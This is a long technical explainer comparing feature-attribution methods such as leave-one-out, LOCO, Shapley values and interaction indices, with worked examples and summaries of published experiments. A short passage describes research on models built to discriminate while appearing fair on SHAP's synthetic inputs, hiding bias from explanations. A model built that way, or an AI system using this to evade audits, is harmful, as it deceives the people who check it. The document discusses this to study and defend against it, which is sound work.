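The Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ are positive because both help when X₃ is missing. MinShap takes each feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of the average, so it gives both features zero.

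In this example MinShap and LOCO are equal, and they select the same features whenever Zheng and Raskutti's main assumption, null monotonicity, holds. Under this assumption, a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, so the smallest contribution is zero exactly when LOCO is zero. MinShap would therefore have no advantage over LOCO for selection if estimates were perfect. Its advantage has to come from limited data, where LOCO estimates can be unstable if features are strongly correlated. Zheng and Raskutti report that MinShap selected features more accurately than existing methods in their experiments.

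The assumption can fail when correlated features are complementary. Suppose someone wants to predict the weight of a jar's contents from the weight of the full jar and the weight of the empty jar. If the weights of the empty jars and the contents vary independently, the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the weight of the contents, so its MinShap score is zero. But subtracting it from the full weight gives the exact weight of the contents. If the weights of the empty jars and the contents each have a variance of 1, the full weight alone explains half the variance in the weight of the contents, so the empty weight has a LOCO score of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 0.25. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome doesn't influence any feature, but here the outcome, the weight of the contents, influences the weight of the full jar.

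### Correcting LOCO for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to adjust LOCO. Their normalised version divides the score by the variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained:

normalised LOCO(j) = LOCO(j) / (unexplained variance of Xⱼ)

In a linear model, the correlation cancels out of the normalised score, leaving βⱼ². For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the score is 0.19/0.19 = 1, the same as without correlation. If a feature is an exact copy of another, the score is 0/0, which is undefined, although the preprint lists it as β² in Case 2 and as zero in Case 4.

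Normalised LOCO also loses the clear meaning that Verdinelli and Wasserman praise in ordinary LOCO. With a correlation of 0.9, dropping a feature raises the error by 0.19, but the normalised score is 1. The normalised score also depends on units, since measuring floor area in square feet instead of square metres changes β but not the ordinary LOCO score. An analyst deciding whether to drop a feature still needs the ordinary score.

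The normalised score removes the effect of correlation only in linear models. For other models, the earlier *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) gives a decorrelated version. It estimates what LOCO would be if feature j were independent of the other features but the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way. The analyst calculates it by combining the value of feature j from one case with the other features from another, and averaging over many such pairs.

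Many of those combinations may never occur in the data, such as a ten-room house with a floor area of 30 square metres. A model's predictions for such a house would be little more than guesses. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, one feature was roughly three times the square of another, so most combinations of the two were impossible, and the decorrelated score was far too low. LOCO avoids this problem because it uses only combinations that occur.

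The decorrelated score also has a first-order bias, which is part of the exchange that Verdinelli and Wasserman call "a Faustian bargain". A first-order bias is roughly proportional to the error of the fitted model. Under suitable smoothness conditions, LOCO and the Shapley value have a second-order bias, which is proportional to the square of that error. If the fitted model is typically off by 0.1, a first-order bias is around 0.1 and a second-order bias around 0.01. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimates that are poor when the correlation is strong, which is when the decorrelated score would be most useful.

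"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" concludes that the normalised LOCO score is the best general choice, and the version published in *Statistical Science* in 2024 keeps that recommendation. In four simulations with 1,000 cases each, the score usually did better than the Shapley value, where "better" meant less affected by correlation. Someone who wants correlated features to share credit wouldn't accept that standard.

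LOCO can also be hard to estimate. In a linear simulation with 21 features, the normalised score from ordinary random forests (averages of many decision trees) was too low, and it fell further as the correlation rose. Verdinelli and Wasserman largely fixed this by fitting a linear regression first and using the forest only for what the regression left unexplained.

### Disentangling the features

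Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that LOCO suits feature selection, where overlapping information is redundant, but that explaining a model may call for crediting every feature that carries the information. Their method divides shared credit by transforming the correlated features into independent ones. It then scores the independent features and passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly they depend on each independent one.

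The calculation is simple for the two features with a correlation of 0.6, where the outcome depends only on the first, with β = 1. The transformation gives each original feature an independent counterpart that accounts for 90 percent of its variance, while the other feature's counterpart accounts for 10 percent. Since the outcome follows the first feature, the two counterparts explain 0.9 and 0.1 of it. The scores passed back are

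first feature: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

second feature: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

These are exactly the Shapley values. The two methods always agree for a linear model with two normally distributed features but can differ with more. Du and colleagues' method therefore also gives credit to a feature that the outcome doesn't depend on, which Verdinelli and Wasserman had counted against the Shapley value. The new paper avoids a contradiction by warning that its scores don't measure what a feature adds to a prediction and shouldn't be used to select features.

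## How much depends on the way an input is removed?

A model that takes an applicant's age as input usually can't run without it, so removing a feature means choosing what to put in its place. That choice can change the feature's score more than the choice between LOO and the Shapley value does.

Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based explanation by three choices: how to remove inputs, which output to explain, and how to summarise the effects. The first two choices determine the value function v. LOO and the Shapley value are different options for the third. For example, Prediction Difference Analysis, a method for explaining image classifiers, and the original definition of SHAP both average the prediction over likely values of the missing features. They differ only in that the first reports LOO scores and the second Shapley values. Someone who compares a LOO score based on a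 grey square with a SHAP value based on sampled data has changed both the removal rule and the summary, and can't tell which change caused a difference.

### The removal rules

- Deletion. The analyst takes a sentence out of a prompt and closes the gap.
- Masking. A placeholder takes the input's place, such as a grey square over part of a photograph or a dummy word in a sentence.
- Fixed baseline. A constant replaces the value. If a lender's model uses age, income and years in work, the analyst might set years in work to 0 or to the average for all applicants.
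- Marginal sampling. The analyst copies years in work from randomly chosen applicants, runs the model on each version and averages the predictions. If the applicant is 22, some versions will have 30 years in work.
- Conditional sampling. The analyst averages only over values that fit the features still present, such as the years in work of other 22-year-olds with similar incomes.
- Refitting. The analyst trains a new model without the feature, as in LOCO.

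Covert and colleagues prove that refitting gives the same v as conditional sampling if every model makes the best possible predictions from its features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule instead samples uniformly from a feature's whole range. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out that this treats all values as equally likely, which may not match the data.

Replacing a removed input with a fixed baseline value is the easiest rule to apply to a table, but the value can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give an example with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of zero. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender gets a Shapley value of 0. If the data code men as 1, his gender gets −10, although the model's prediction for him is the same. The LOO scores are also 0 and −10, because the two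 methods agree on linear models. Using the average as the baseline solves this problem, but the baseline person is then half male and half female.

Covert and colleagues found a similar problem with images of handwritten digits. If pixels are removed by replacing them with black, every pixel that is already black scores zero because nothing changes. This includes the pixels in the gap at the top of a 4, even though that gap distinguishes it from a 9.

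### XOR under five rules

The table shows XOR at (1, 1) again. For the last two rows, suppose that each digit is 1 in half of the data and that the two digits are equal in 90 percent of cases.

| Removal rule | v, no digits | v, one digit | v, both digits | LOO of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Baseline of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
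| Marginal sampling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but LOO ranges from −1 to 0. How LOO compares with the Shapley value also changes. With a baseline of 1 the two agree, but LOO is twice the Shapley value under conditional sampling and ten times under marginal sampling.

LOO can differ from the Shapley value even when the features are statistically independent. In the third row, uniform sampling makes the digits independent, but LOO is −1/2 and the Shapley value is −1/4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes LOO as an estimate of the Shapley value that is unbiased when the removed features are independent of the rest. This holds only if "independent" means that the features don't interact in the model.

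### Credit for features the model doesn't use

Researchers disagree most about whether to use marginal or conditional sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling with a model that has two binary features and outputs the first one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In their data the two features are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. For the input (1, 1), v is 1/2, the average output, when no features are present, and 1 when both are. Conditional sampling gives the missing feature the same value as the one present, so v is also 1 when only one is present. Marginal sampling draws the missing feature independently of the one present, so v is still 1/2 when only the second is present.

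| Removal rule | LOO of x₁ | LOO of x₂ | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Janzing and colleagues object to the last number because the model ignores x₂. LOO gives an ignored feature zero under either rule, since removing only that feature leaves the model with everything it uses. But conditional sampling makes x₁ redundant, so LOO gives x₁ zero too. If the features were equal in only 90 percent of cases, the conditional LOO scores would be 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the conditional Shapley values would be 0.3 and 0.2.

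Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for marginal sampling. An analyst who sets one of a program's inputs by hand leaves the others as they were, so the missing features should vary as they normally do, regardless of the values of the features present. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an approximation because it was easier to compute. According to Janzing and colleagues, SHAP should have been defined with marginal sampling, so attempts to approximate the original definition more closely were making SHAP worse.

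Chen, Janizek and colleagues say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model, without body mass index as an input, to predict whether people would die within five years. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. The auditor in the earlier lending example would want this kind of attribution.

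They also ran an experiment for each purpose. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. However, the model was linear in the log-odds, and for a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is

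coefficient × (the feature's value − its average)

A feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to perform best. LOO with the average as the baseline gives the same scores.

The second, more informative experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because genes that the model didn't use also received credit. An analyst looking for causes in the world may therefore want to credit features that the model doesn't use.

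Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional sampling requires a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, and the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose feature A adds 4 when it comes first and 1 when B is already present. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. If the analyst adds an exact copy of B, A comes first in only a third of the orders, so its Shapley value falls to 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, while its LOO score stays at 1.

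A third approach uses knowledge of how features cause one another. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A feature that comes last in all these orders gets exactly its LOO score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and changes v instead, so a feature also gets credit for its effects on other features. Both methods need causal knowledge that analysts often lack.

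### Inputs unlike anything in training

Marginal sampling, in turn, can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which a third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but marginal sampling might replace it with −1. As with the ten-room house of 30 square metres, the model's output for such an input may be arbitrary. LOO has this problem too, since removing the third feature alone is enough to create the impossible input.

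Someone could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others on models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the unrealistic inputs SHAP generates, so that the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how removal distorts predictions. In one example, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan that don't matter, it predicts "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They ran similar tests on medical images, medical questions given to the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and tables of patient data. The distortion depended strongly on how much of the input they removed.

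They measured distortion by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes changed. This measure isn't ideal because even a perfect model's predictions would shift towards the most common class, which would be its best guess every time with almost all the evidence missing. The brain scan is better evidence because the tumour was still visible.

The Shapley value involves removing many more inputs at once than LOO does. For a context of 98 sentences, LOO removes only one at a time, whereas the sets in the Shapley average lack 49 on average. But this doesn't always make the Shapley value less accurate. Suppose that removing any k of n inputs lowers the output by b(k) only because the result looks strange. This raises every LOO score by b(1) and every Shapley value by b(n)/n, since the Shapley value divides the total distortion equally among the inputs. Here are two cases with ten inputs.

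| Distortion from removing one input | Distortion from removing all ten | Error in each LOO score | Error in each Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

LOO is more accurate if the model works well with one gap but badly with many, whereas the Shapley value is more accurate if the first grey square causes most of the distortion. The distortion changes neither ranking in this simple case, but in practice it depends on which inputs are missing as well as how many.

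Sridhar and colleagues reduced the distortion with a linear adjustment to the model's outputs, which often worked better than retraining the whole model. Because they fitted the adjustment to make predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones, it could also hide a real loss of evidence. More natural replacements gave inconsistent results, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the distortion on two of three tabular datasets.

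Unrealistic inputs don't necessarily make an explanation look worse to readers. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the clarity of Shapley values, not their accuracy, and found them clearest when the method sampled each missing feature separately. Sampling this way ignores even the correlations among the missing features, so it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal sampling.

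### Deleting text

Deletion often leaves a prompt that a person could have written, but it can remove more than the analyst intends. In the museum prompt, sentence B is "On Fridays it stays open three hours longer." Deleting sentence A removes both the closing time and the noun that "it" refers to, so A's LOO score includes any effect of both losses. The problem comes up more often for the Shapley value, because it uses four prompts that contain B, and two of them lack A.

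Deletion also moves all the later text to earlier positions. Sridhar and colleagues note that a language model's representation of a token often depends on its position, so the output may change for that reason alone. A placeholder of the same length keeps the positions but puts strange text in the prompt. In their main experiments, Sridhar and colleagues used the string "UNKWORDS", which is unlikely to have appeared in a medical question in most models' training data. The analyst could instead replace sentence A with "The museum has a café", which keeps the noun and reads naturally. The score would then measure the difference between the effects of the two sentences, including any effect of mentioning the café.

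### Tests that favour their own rule

Many tests of attribution methods also remove inputs, so the result can depend on whether the test and the method use the same removal rule. Covert and colleagues demonstrated this on 100 handwritten digits. They deleted pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measured how much the classifier's error rose, so larger numbers in the table are better. They approximated the "conditional" rule by training a second model to match the original's predictions when pixels were missing.

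| Rule used to compute the scores | LOO, test sets pixels to zero | Shapley, test sets pixels to zero | LOO, test uses a new model | Shapley, test uses a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 4.80 | 10.29 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Marginal | 4.29 | 6.80 | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| Conditional | 1.49 | 4.44 | 0.30 | 3.73 |

When the test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, scores based on a zero baseline did best. Another test used a new model trained with missing pixels and didn't copy any method's rule for removing them. In that test, the zero baseline did worst for Shapley values and conditional sampling did best.

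For LOO, however, conditional sampling did worst in both tests. The surrounding pixels nearly always reveal the value of a single missing pixel, so every LOO score is close to zero and noise determines the ranking. The best removal rule therefore depends on which score it is for. The Shapley value beat LOO in every row, but Covert and colleagues point out that the test deletes sets of every size, which matches how the Shapley value weights them.

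### Stability

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far the scores can move when the input changes slightly. With n inputs, the change in the whole list of scores is at most

2√n × g × (the change in the input)

The factor 2√n is the same for LOO and the Shapley value, but g depends on the removal rule. For a fixed baseline or marginal sampling, g is L, the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. For conditional sampling, g is L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change with those present. Conditional scores can be less stable because a small change in one feature may also change the values sampled for the others.

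The factor 2√n is the same for both scores because an error of at most ε in each value of v shifts either score by at most 2ε, as with nearly additive models. Lin and colleagues also prove a limit based on the combined size of the errors over all subsets. Its factor is √(n + 1) for LOO and √(2/n) for the Shapley value, or 9.9 and 0.14 for 98 inputs. Unrelated errors can cancel in the Shapley value because it averages many differences, while LOO uses only one. The Shapley value's advantage assumes that every subset is evaluated, which is impossible with 98 inputs.

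Conditional sampling is more stable when the model changes. If two models agree on every realistic input, their conditional scores are identical, but their marginal scores may differ. This makes it harder to hide discrimination with the trick that Slack and others described. Lin and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations, although their limits were often far larger than the changes they observed.

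### Probability or log-odds

The choice of which output to explain, the second of Covert and colleagues' three choices, can also create or remove interactions. Classifiers usually add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the total into a probability. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a fall of about 2.3 in log-odds, while the slightly larger fall from 0.55 to 0.54 is only 0.04 in log-odds.

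Suppose two inputs each add 3 to the log-odds, whatever else is present. The inputs don't interact on that scale, so each has a LOO score and a Shapley value of 3. When measured in probability, both values depend on the model's output with neither input present.

| Probability with neither | Probability with one | Probability with both | LOO of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
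| 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.249 |
| 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.249 |

The inputs look redundant in the first row because either one alone brings the probability close to its maximum, and complementary in the second because neither alone raises the probability far above zero. An analyst who sees a low LOO score and a high Shapley value should therefore check the log-odds before concluding that two inputs contain the same information.

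LOO has an advantage over Shapley values when the scale changes. A change of scale that keeps higher values higher can't alter the sign or order of LOO scores for a single prediction, because each score compares v(N without i) with the same v(N). It can alter both for Shapley values. In the museum prompt, sentence C has a Shapley value of 0 in log-probability but −0.08 in probability, because the decrease it causes when A and B are present is much larger on the probability scale than the small increase it causes alone.

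If the removal rule involves sampling, the analyst also has to decide whether to average the outputs before or after converting them to another scale, such as log-odds. Suppose two sampled replacements give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, which is 1.1 in log-odds, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.5.

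## How strong are interactions in real models, and how can they be measured?

LOO and Shapley scores are equal when inputs don't interact, so the choice between them matters only if a model's interactions are large. Some researchers who measured interactions in language models found that the output is close to a sum of separate contributions from each sentence, while others found that interactions account for about half of the output's variation. These results differ partly because the researchers measured interactions in different ways.

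### Removing two inputs at once

The simplest test is to remove two inputs separately and then together:

pair(j, k) = v(N) − v(N without j) − v(N without k) + v(N without both)

The interaction between inputs j and k is the model's output with both present, minus its output with j removed, minus its output with k removed, plus its output with both removed. This equals LOO(j) + LOO(k) minus the drop in output from removing both, so it is zero if the two individual drops add up to the joint drop. For the AND of two inputs, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For OR, which needs only one of them, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

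An interaction that involves only one of the two inputs, or neither, cancels out of the four terms. What remains is the sum from the earlier formula for removing two inputs together:

pair(j, k) = the sum of I(T) over all T that contain both j and k

For the closing time and the Friday extension in the museum prompt, the result is −1 + 4 + 6 − 6.5 = 2.5.

If no interaction involves more than two inputs, an input's LOO score minus its Shapley value is exactly half the sum of its pair scores. But pair removal fails with three copies of an input in the same way that LOO fails with two. If a prompt contains three copies of a document and any one is enough, v is 1 in all four terms, so the score for any two copies is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, even though the copies are completely redundant.

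### iLOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, apply the same idea to models refitted without one or two features:

iLOCO(j, k) = LOCO(j) + LOCO(k) − LOCO(j and k together)

iLOCO is the pair formula with v equal to the negative of the average error. Little and colleagues also give two ways to compute confidence intervals for it. In the simpler one, the analyst trains four models on half of the data (with all features, without j, without k and without both) and combines their errors on each case in the other half into one iLOCO value. The average of these values is the estimate, and their spread gives the interval. The faster one trains thousands of small models, each on a random sample of cases and features. To predict without a feature, it averages the models that didn't use that feature, so it doesn't need new models for each pair.

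Little and colleagues' main experiment used simulated data with 500 cases and ten features. Five features affected the outcome separately, and the product of the first two had an additional effect of adjustable strength. They ranked all 45 pairs of features and counted how often the correct pair came first in 20 repetitions. Both versions of iLOCO ranked it first more often than three existing methods did. For a pair with no interaction, the 90 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time when the sample was large enough.

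Another simulation used the product of three features instead. Little and colleagues treat the first two features as a pair with no interaction here, but the simpler version still ranked that pair first about a quarter of the time. They suggest that splitting the data made the estimates unstable. Another explanation is that a three-way interaction counts towards all three of its pairs, so each pair should come first about a third of the time. The faster version almost never ranked the pair first, but each of its small models used only two of the ten features, so none of them could contain a three-way interaction.

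Correlation also affects iLOCO. Little and colleagues note that two important features that overlap get a strongly negative score, and they recommend using this to find features that LOCO misses. In the earlier example, where the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + noise and the correlation is 0.9, iLOCO is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42. Correlation can also make the score positive when there is no interaction, although they read a positive score as a sign of an important one. With a correlation of −0.9, iLOCO is 0.19 + 0.19 − 0.2 = 0.18 for the same additive outcome.

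In their results on real data, one of the highest-scoring pairs in a dataset of 1,728 cars was "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car has both, so the score can't measure the effect of having them together. It probably reflects how the table divides the number of doors into separate columns. A dataset of 15,972 cocktail recipes gave more plausible results, such as an interaction between coffee liqueur and espresso in predicting a drink's rating.

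### Shapley values for pairs

Pair removal counts a three-way interaction in full for each of its three pairs, just as LOO counts it in full for each input. Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to pairs and larger groups so that the scores still add up to the total. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for two such indices. When only single inputs and pairs are scored, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each input its individual effect and each pair its own interaction, then divides every larger interaction equally among the pairs inside it. Faith-Shap instead finds the single and pair scores that best approximate v, using weights that would produce ordinary Shapley values if only single inputs were scored.

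The AND of three inputs has one interaction, I(T) = 1 for all three together. Any two of the inputs have no interaction of their own, but they get the following scores:

| Method | Score of each input | Score of each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LOO and pair removal | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Faith-Shap gives each input a negative score even though adding an input never lowers the output. These negative scores offset the pair scores, which add up to 1.5. If no interaction involves more than two inputs, all three methods give a pair the same score.

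### A few large interactions among many inputs

Standard methods for computing these indices consider every group of inputs up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 inputs in practice. Kang and colleagues developed SPEX to handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few interactions are large and that most of those involve few inputs.

SPEX represents v as a sum of terms F(T), one for each set T. A term counts as positive when an even number of the inputs in T are present and as negative when the number is odd. Finding the large terms takes three steps:

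1. SPEX runs the model on carefully chosen families of subsets. From the outputs of each family it can calculate a few hundred sums, each containing a different group of the terms. Because large terms are rare, many sums contain only one.
2. It runs the family again with certain inputs switched, so that present inputs become absent and absent ones present. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched inputs. After enough repetitions, the pattern of reversals reveals which inputs are in T. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line.
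3. It subtracts the terms it has found from all the sums, which may leave other large terms on their own, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on DROP (questions that require arithmetic or counting over a paragraph) and on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles). The classifier DistilBERT judged the reviews, and the small language model Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. They removed inputs by replacing them with a placeholder. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random subsets of the inputs, using R², the share of the variation in the output that the explanation predicts.

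| Dataset | Number of inputs | Model calls | R² of the best single-input scores | R² of SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
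| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The single-input column also measures how additive each model is. With enough data, the best set of single-input scores misses only the variation that comes from interactions, so interactions account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variation in these rows.

SHAP often had an R² below zero, meaning it did worse than predicting the average every time. This is weak evidence about how well Shapley values divide credit, because the test weights every subset equally, which suits the Banzhaf value better.

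A case study by Kang and colleagues shows that scores for individual words can hide interactions between them. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever". The model wrongly answered "false" 92 percent of the time. SHAP showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, namely the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which is consistent with the interaction but is not the only possible explanation.

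### Interactions that come in layers

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls by using another pattern. When a set has a large term, the sets made by leaving out one member usually have large terms too. In 20 examples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks, more than 80 percent of these smaller sets also had terms among the largest.

This pattern comes partly from how SPEX represents v. For the AND of two inputs, F has size 1/4 for the empty set, each input and the pair. The terms therefore look perfectly layered, even though neither input has any effect alone.

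The pattern is still useful for finding interactions. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random subsets and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the outputs. These trees are good at learning layered interactions. ProxySPEX then calculates the terms F(T) directly from the trees and keeps the largest. In two of the tasks, about 200 terms were enough.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 inputs (image patches and caption words). ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. For 100 inputs, the largest number of calls tested was about 5,300. Its R² was on average about 15 to 25 percent higher than that of LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. LASSO stopped improving as the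 number of calls grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that LASSO's errors came from missing interactions rather than too little data. They also found that ProxySPEX's trees do worse when large interactions aren't accompanied by interactions among subsets of the same inputs.

The ProxySPEX paper also applied its method to parts of a model instead of parts of a prompt. The inputs were attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, and the value function v was Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers than in early ones. When many heads were removed, choosing them with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than choosing them with LASSO.

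### Evidence that prompts are nearly additive

Liu and colleagues found very different behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. They removed each paragraph from the full context and compared the fall in log-probability with the sum of the LOO scores of the paragraph's sentences. The correlation was 0.97. AttriBoT uses this result to save time by checking whole paragraphs before sentences.

The correlation is strong evidence that sentences within a paragraph seldom interact much when the rest of the context is present, but it doesn't show that the whole prompt is additive. Suppose an answer needs one sentence from each of two paragraphs, as HotpotQA answers often do, and v is 1 with both sentences and 0 otherwise. Removing either sentence lowers v by 1, so each has a LOO score of 1, and removing either paragraph also lowers v by 1. The paragraph results match the sentence sums perfectly, although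 the whole output comes from an interaction and each sentence's Shapley value is only 1/2. The correlation could also be high if every paragraph's effect were half the sum of its sentence scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested additivity more broadly with ContextCite, a method that removes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The linear model made good predictions for this context after only 32 random subsets. With 256, its predictions were also broadly accurate for random examples from a news-summary dataset and two question-answering datasets.

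### Why the measurements differ

Part of the gap comes from comparing different statistics. For a linear fit, R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results, so an R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of 0.73, which is still well below 0.97.

The task seems to matter, since single-input scores predicted DROP results less well than film-review results at similar lengths. A reviewer's praise and complaints can add up, but answering a question about the difference between two numbers requires both numbers. The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because both the 0.97 correlation and some of the lowest R² values come from HotpotQA.

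Smaller units may interact more, because a word often depends on its neighbours. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences on DROP, their linear model predicted the effects of removal less well. They suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, or that each answer depends on more of them. But Kang and colleagues' single-input scores did better on words in film reviews than on sentences in HotpotQA, so larger units don't guarantee additivity.

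The measured strength of interactions also depends on the output scale. In the earlier example, two inputs each add 3 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.5. A linear model fits the log-odds perfectly, but the best linear fit to the log-probability has an R² of 0.73. The difference in scale could explain some of the gap between the ContextCite results, which use log-odds, and the SPEX results on questions, which use the average log-probability per token. It can't explain the film-review results, because Kang and colleagues measured those on the classifier's raw score before its conversion to a probability.

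The results probably differ from those of Liu and colleagues mainly because the studies tested different subsets. Liu and colleagues removed one sentence or paragraph at a time from an otherwise complete context, while Kang and colleagues replaced about half of the inputs with placeholders. When half of the text is missing, a backup that has no effect in the full context can matter a great deal, and so can the distortion from the placeholders. But ContextCite also removes about half of the sentences, so the choice of subsets doesn't explain why its linear models did well. The studies also used different models and removal rules. Testing all the measures on the same prompts with one model would help separate these explanations.

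LOO and Shapley scores can disagree even when a linear model fits very accurately. Suppose eight documents each add 1 to the output, and two others are copies of each other that add a total of 1 if at least one is present. Over random subsets, the best linear model has an R² of 0.97, because the copies' interaction is a small part of the total variation. Yet each copy has a LOO score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. An analyst who suspects that two passages repeat each other should remove both and compute their pair score, even if a linear model fits the whole prompt well.

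### Should negative interactions count?

Redundancy and saturation make interactions negative, and Chang and colleagues argue that both are common in neural networks. For example, max pooling, an operation in many image models, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the others become redundant. They think Shapley values are misleading in such cases. They object to efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, which they say makes sense when cooperation is always beneficial and so every player wants to join the full group. If players' roles overlap, the fixed total means some capable players must get low scores.

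To show where the low scores come from, they rewrite the Shapley value as a sum of steps. Imagine the inputs arriving in a random order. Input i starts with the amount it would add alone, and each earlier input raises or lowers that amount. The result is i's marginal contribution, and averaging it over all orders gives the Shapley value. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), includes the steps that raise the amount and ignores those that lower it.

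API equals the Shapley value when v is supermodular, because no step lowers the amount. When v is submodular, no step raises it, so API equals the add-one-first score. Both of Chang and colleagues' numerical examples are submodular, so calculating the add-one-first score, which is much simpler, would have given the same answers.

The results for earlier examples show when ignoring negative interactions helps:

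| Example | LOO of each input | Shapley value of each input | API of each input | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two *Andor* passages | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Two heaters | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

API works well for someone looking for a hidden instruction in the *Andor* prompt, since neither passage can mask the other. In the heater example, it gives both heaters full credit and doesn't show that the room would be more comfortable with one of them off. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They say that discarding negative interactions could misrepresent an input when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. They also try versions that keep part of the negative steps.

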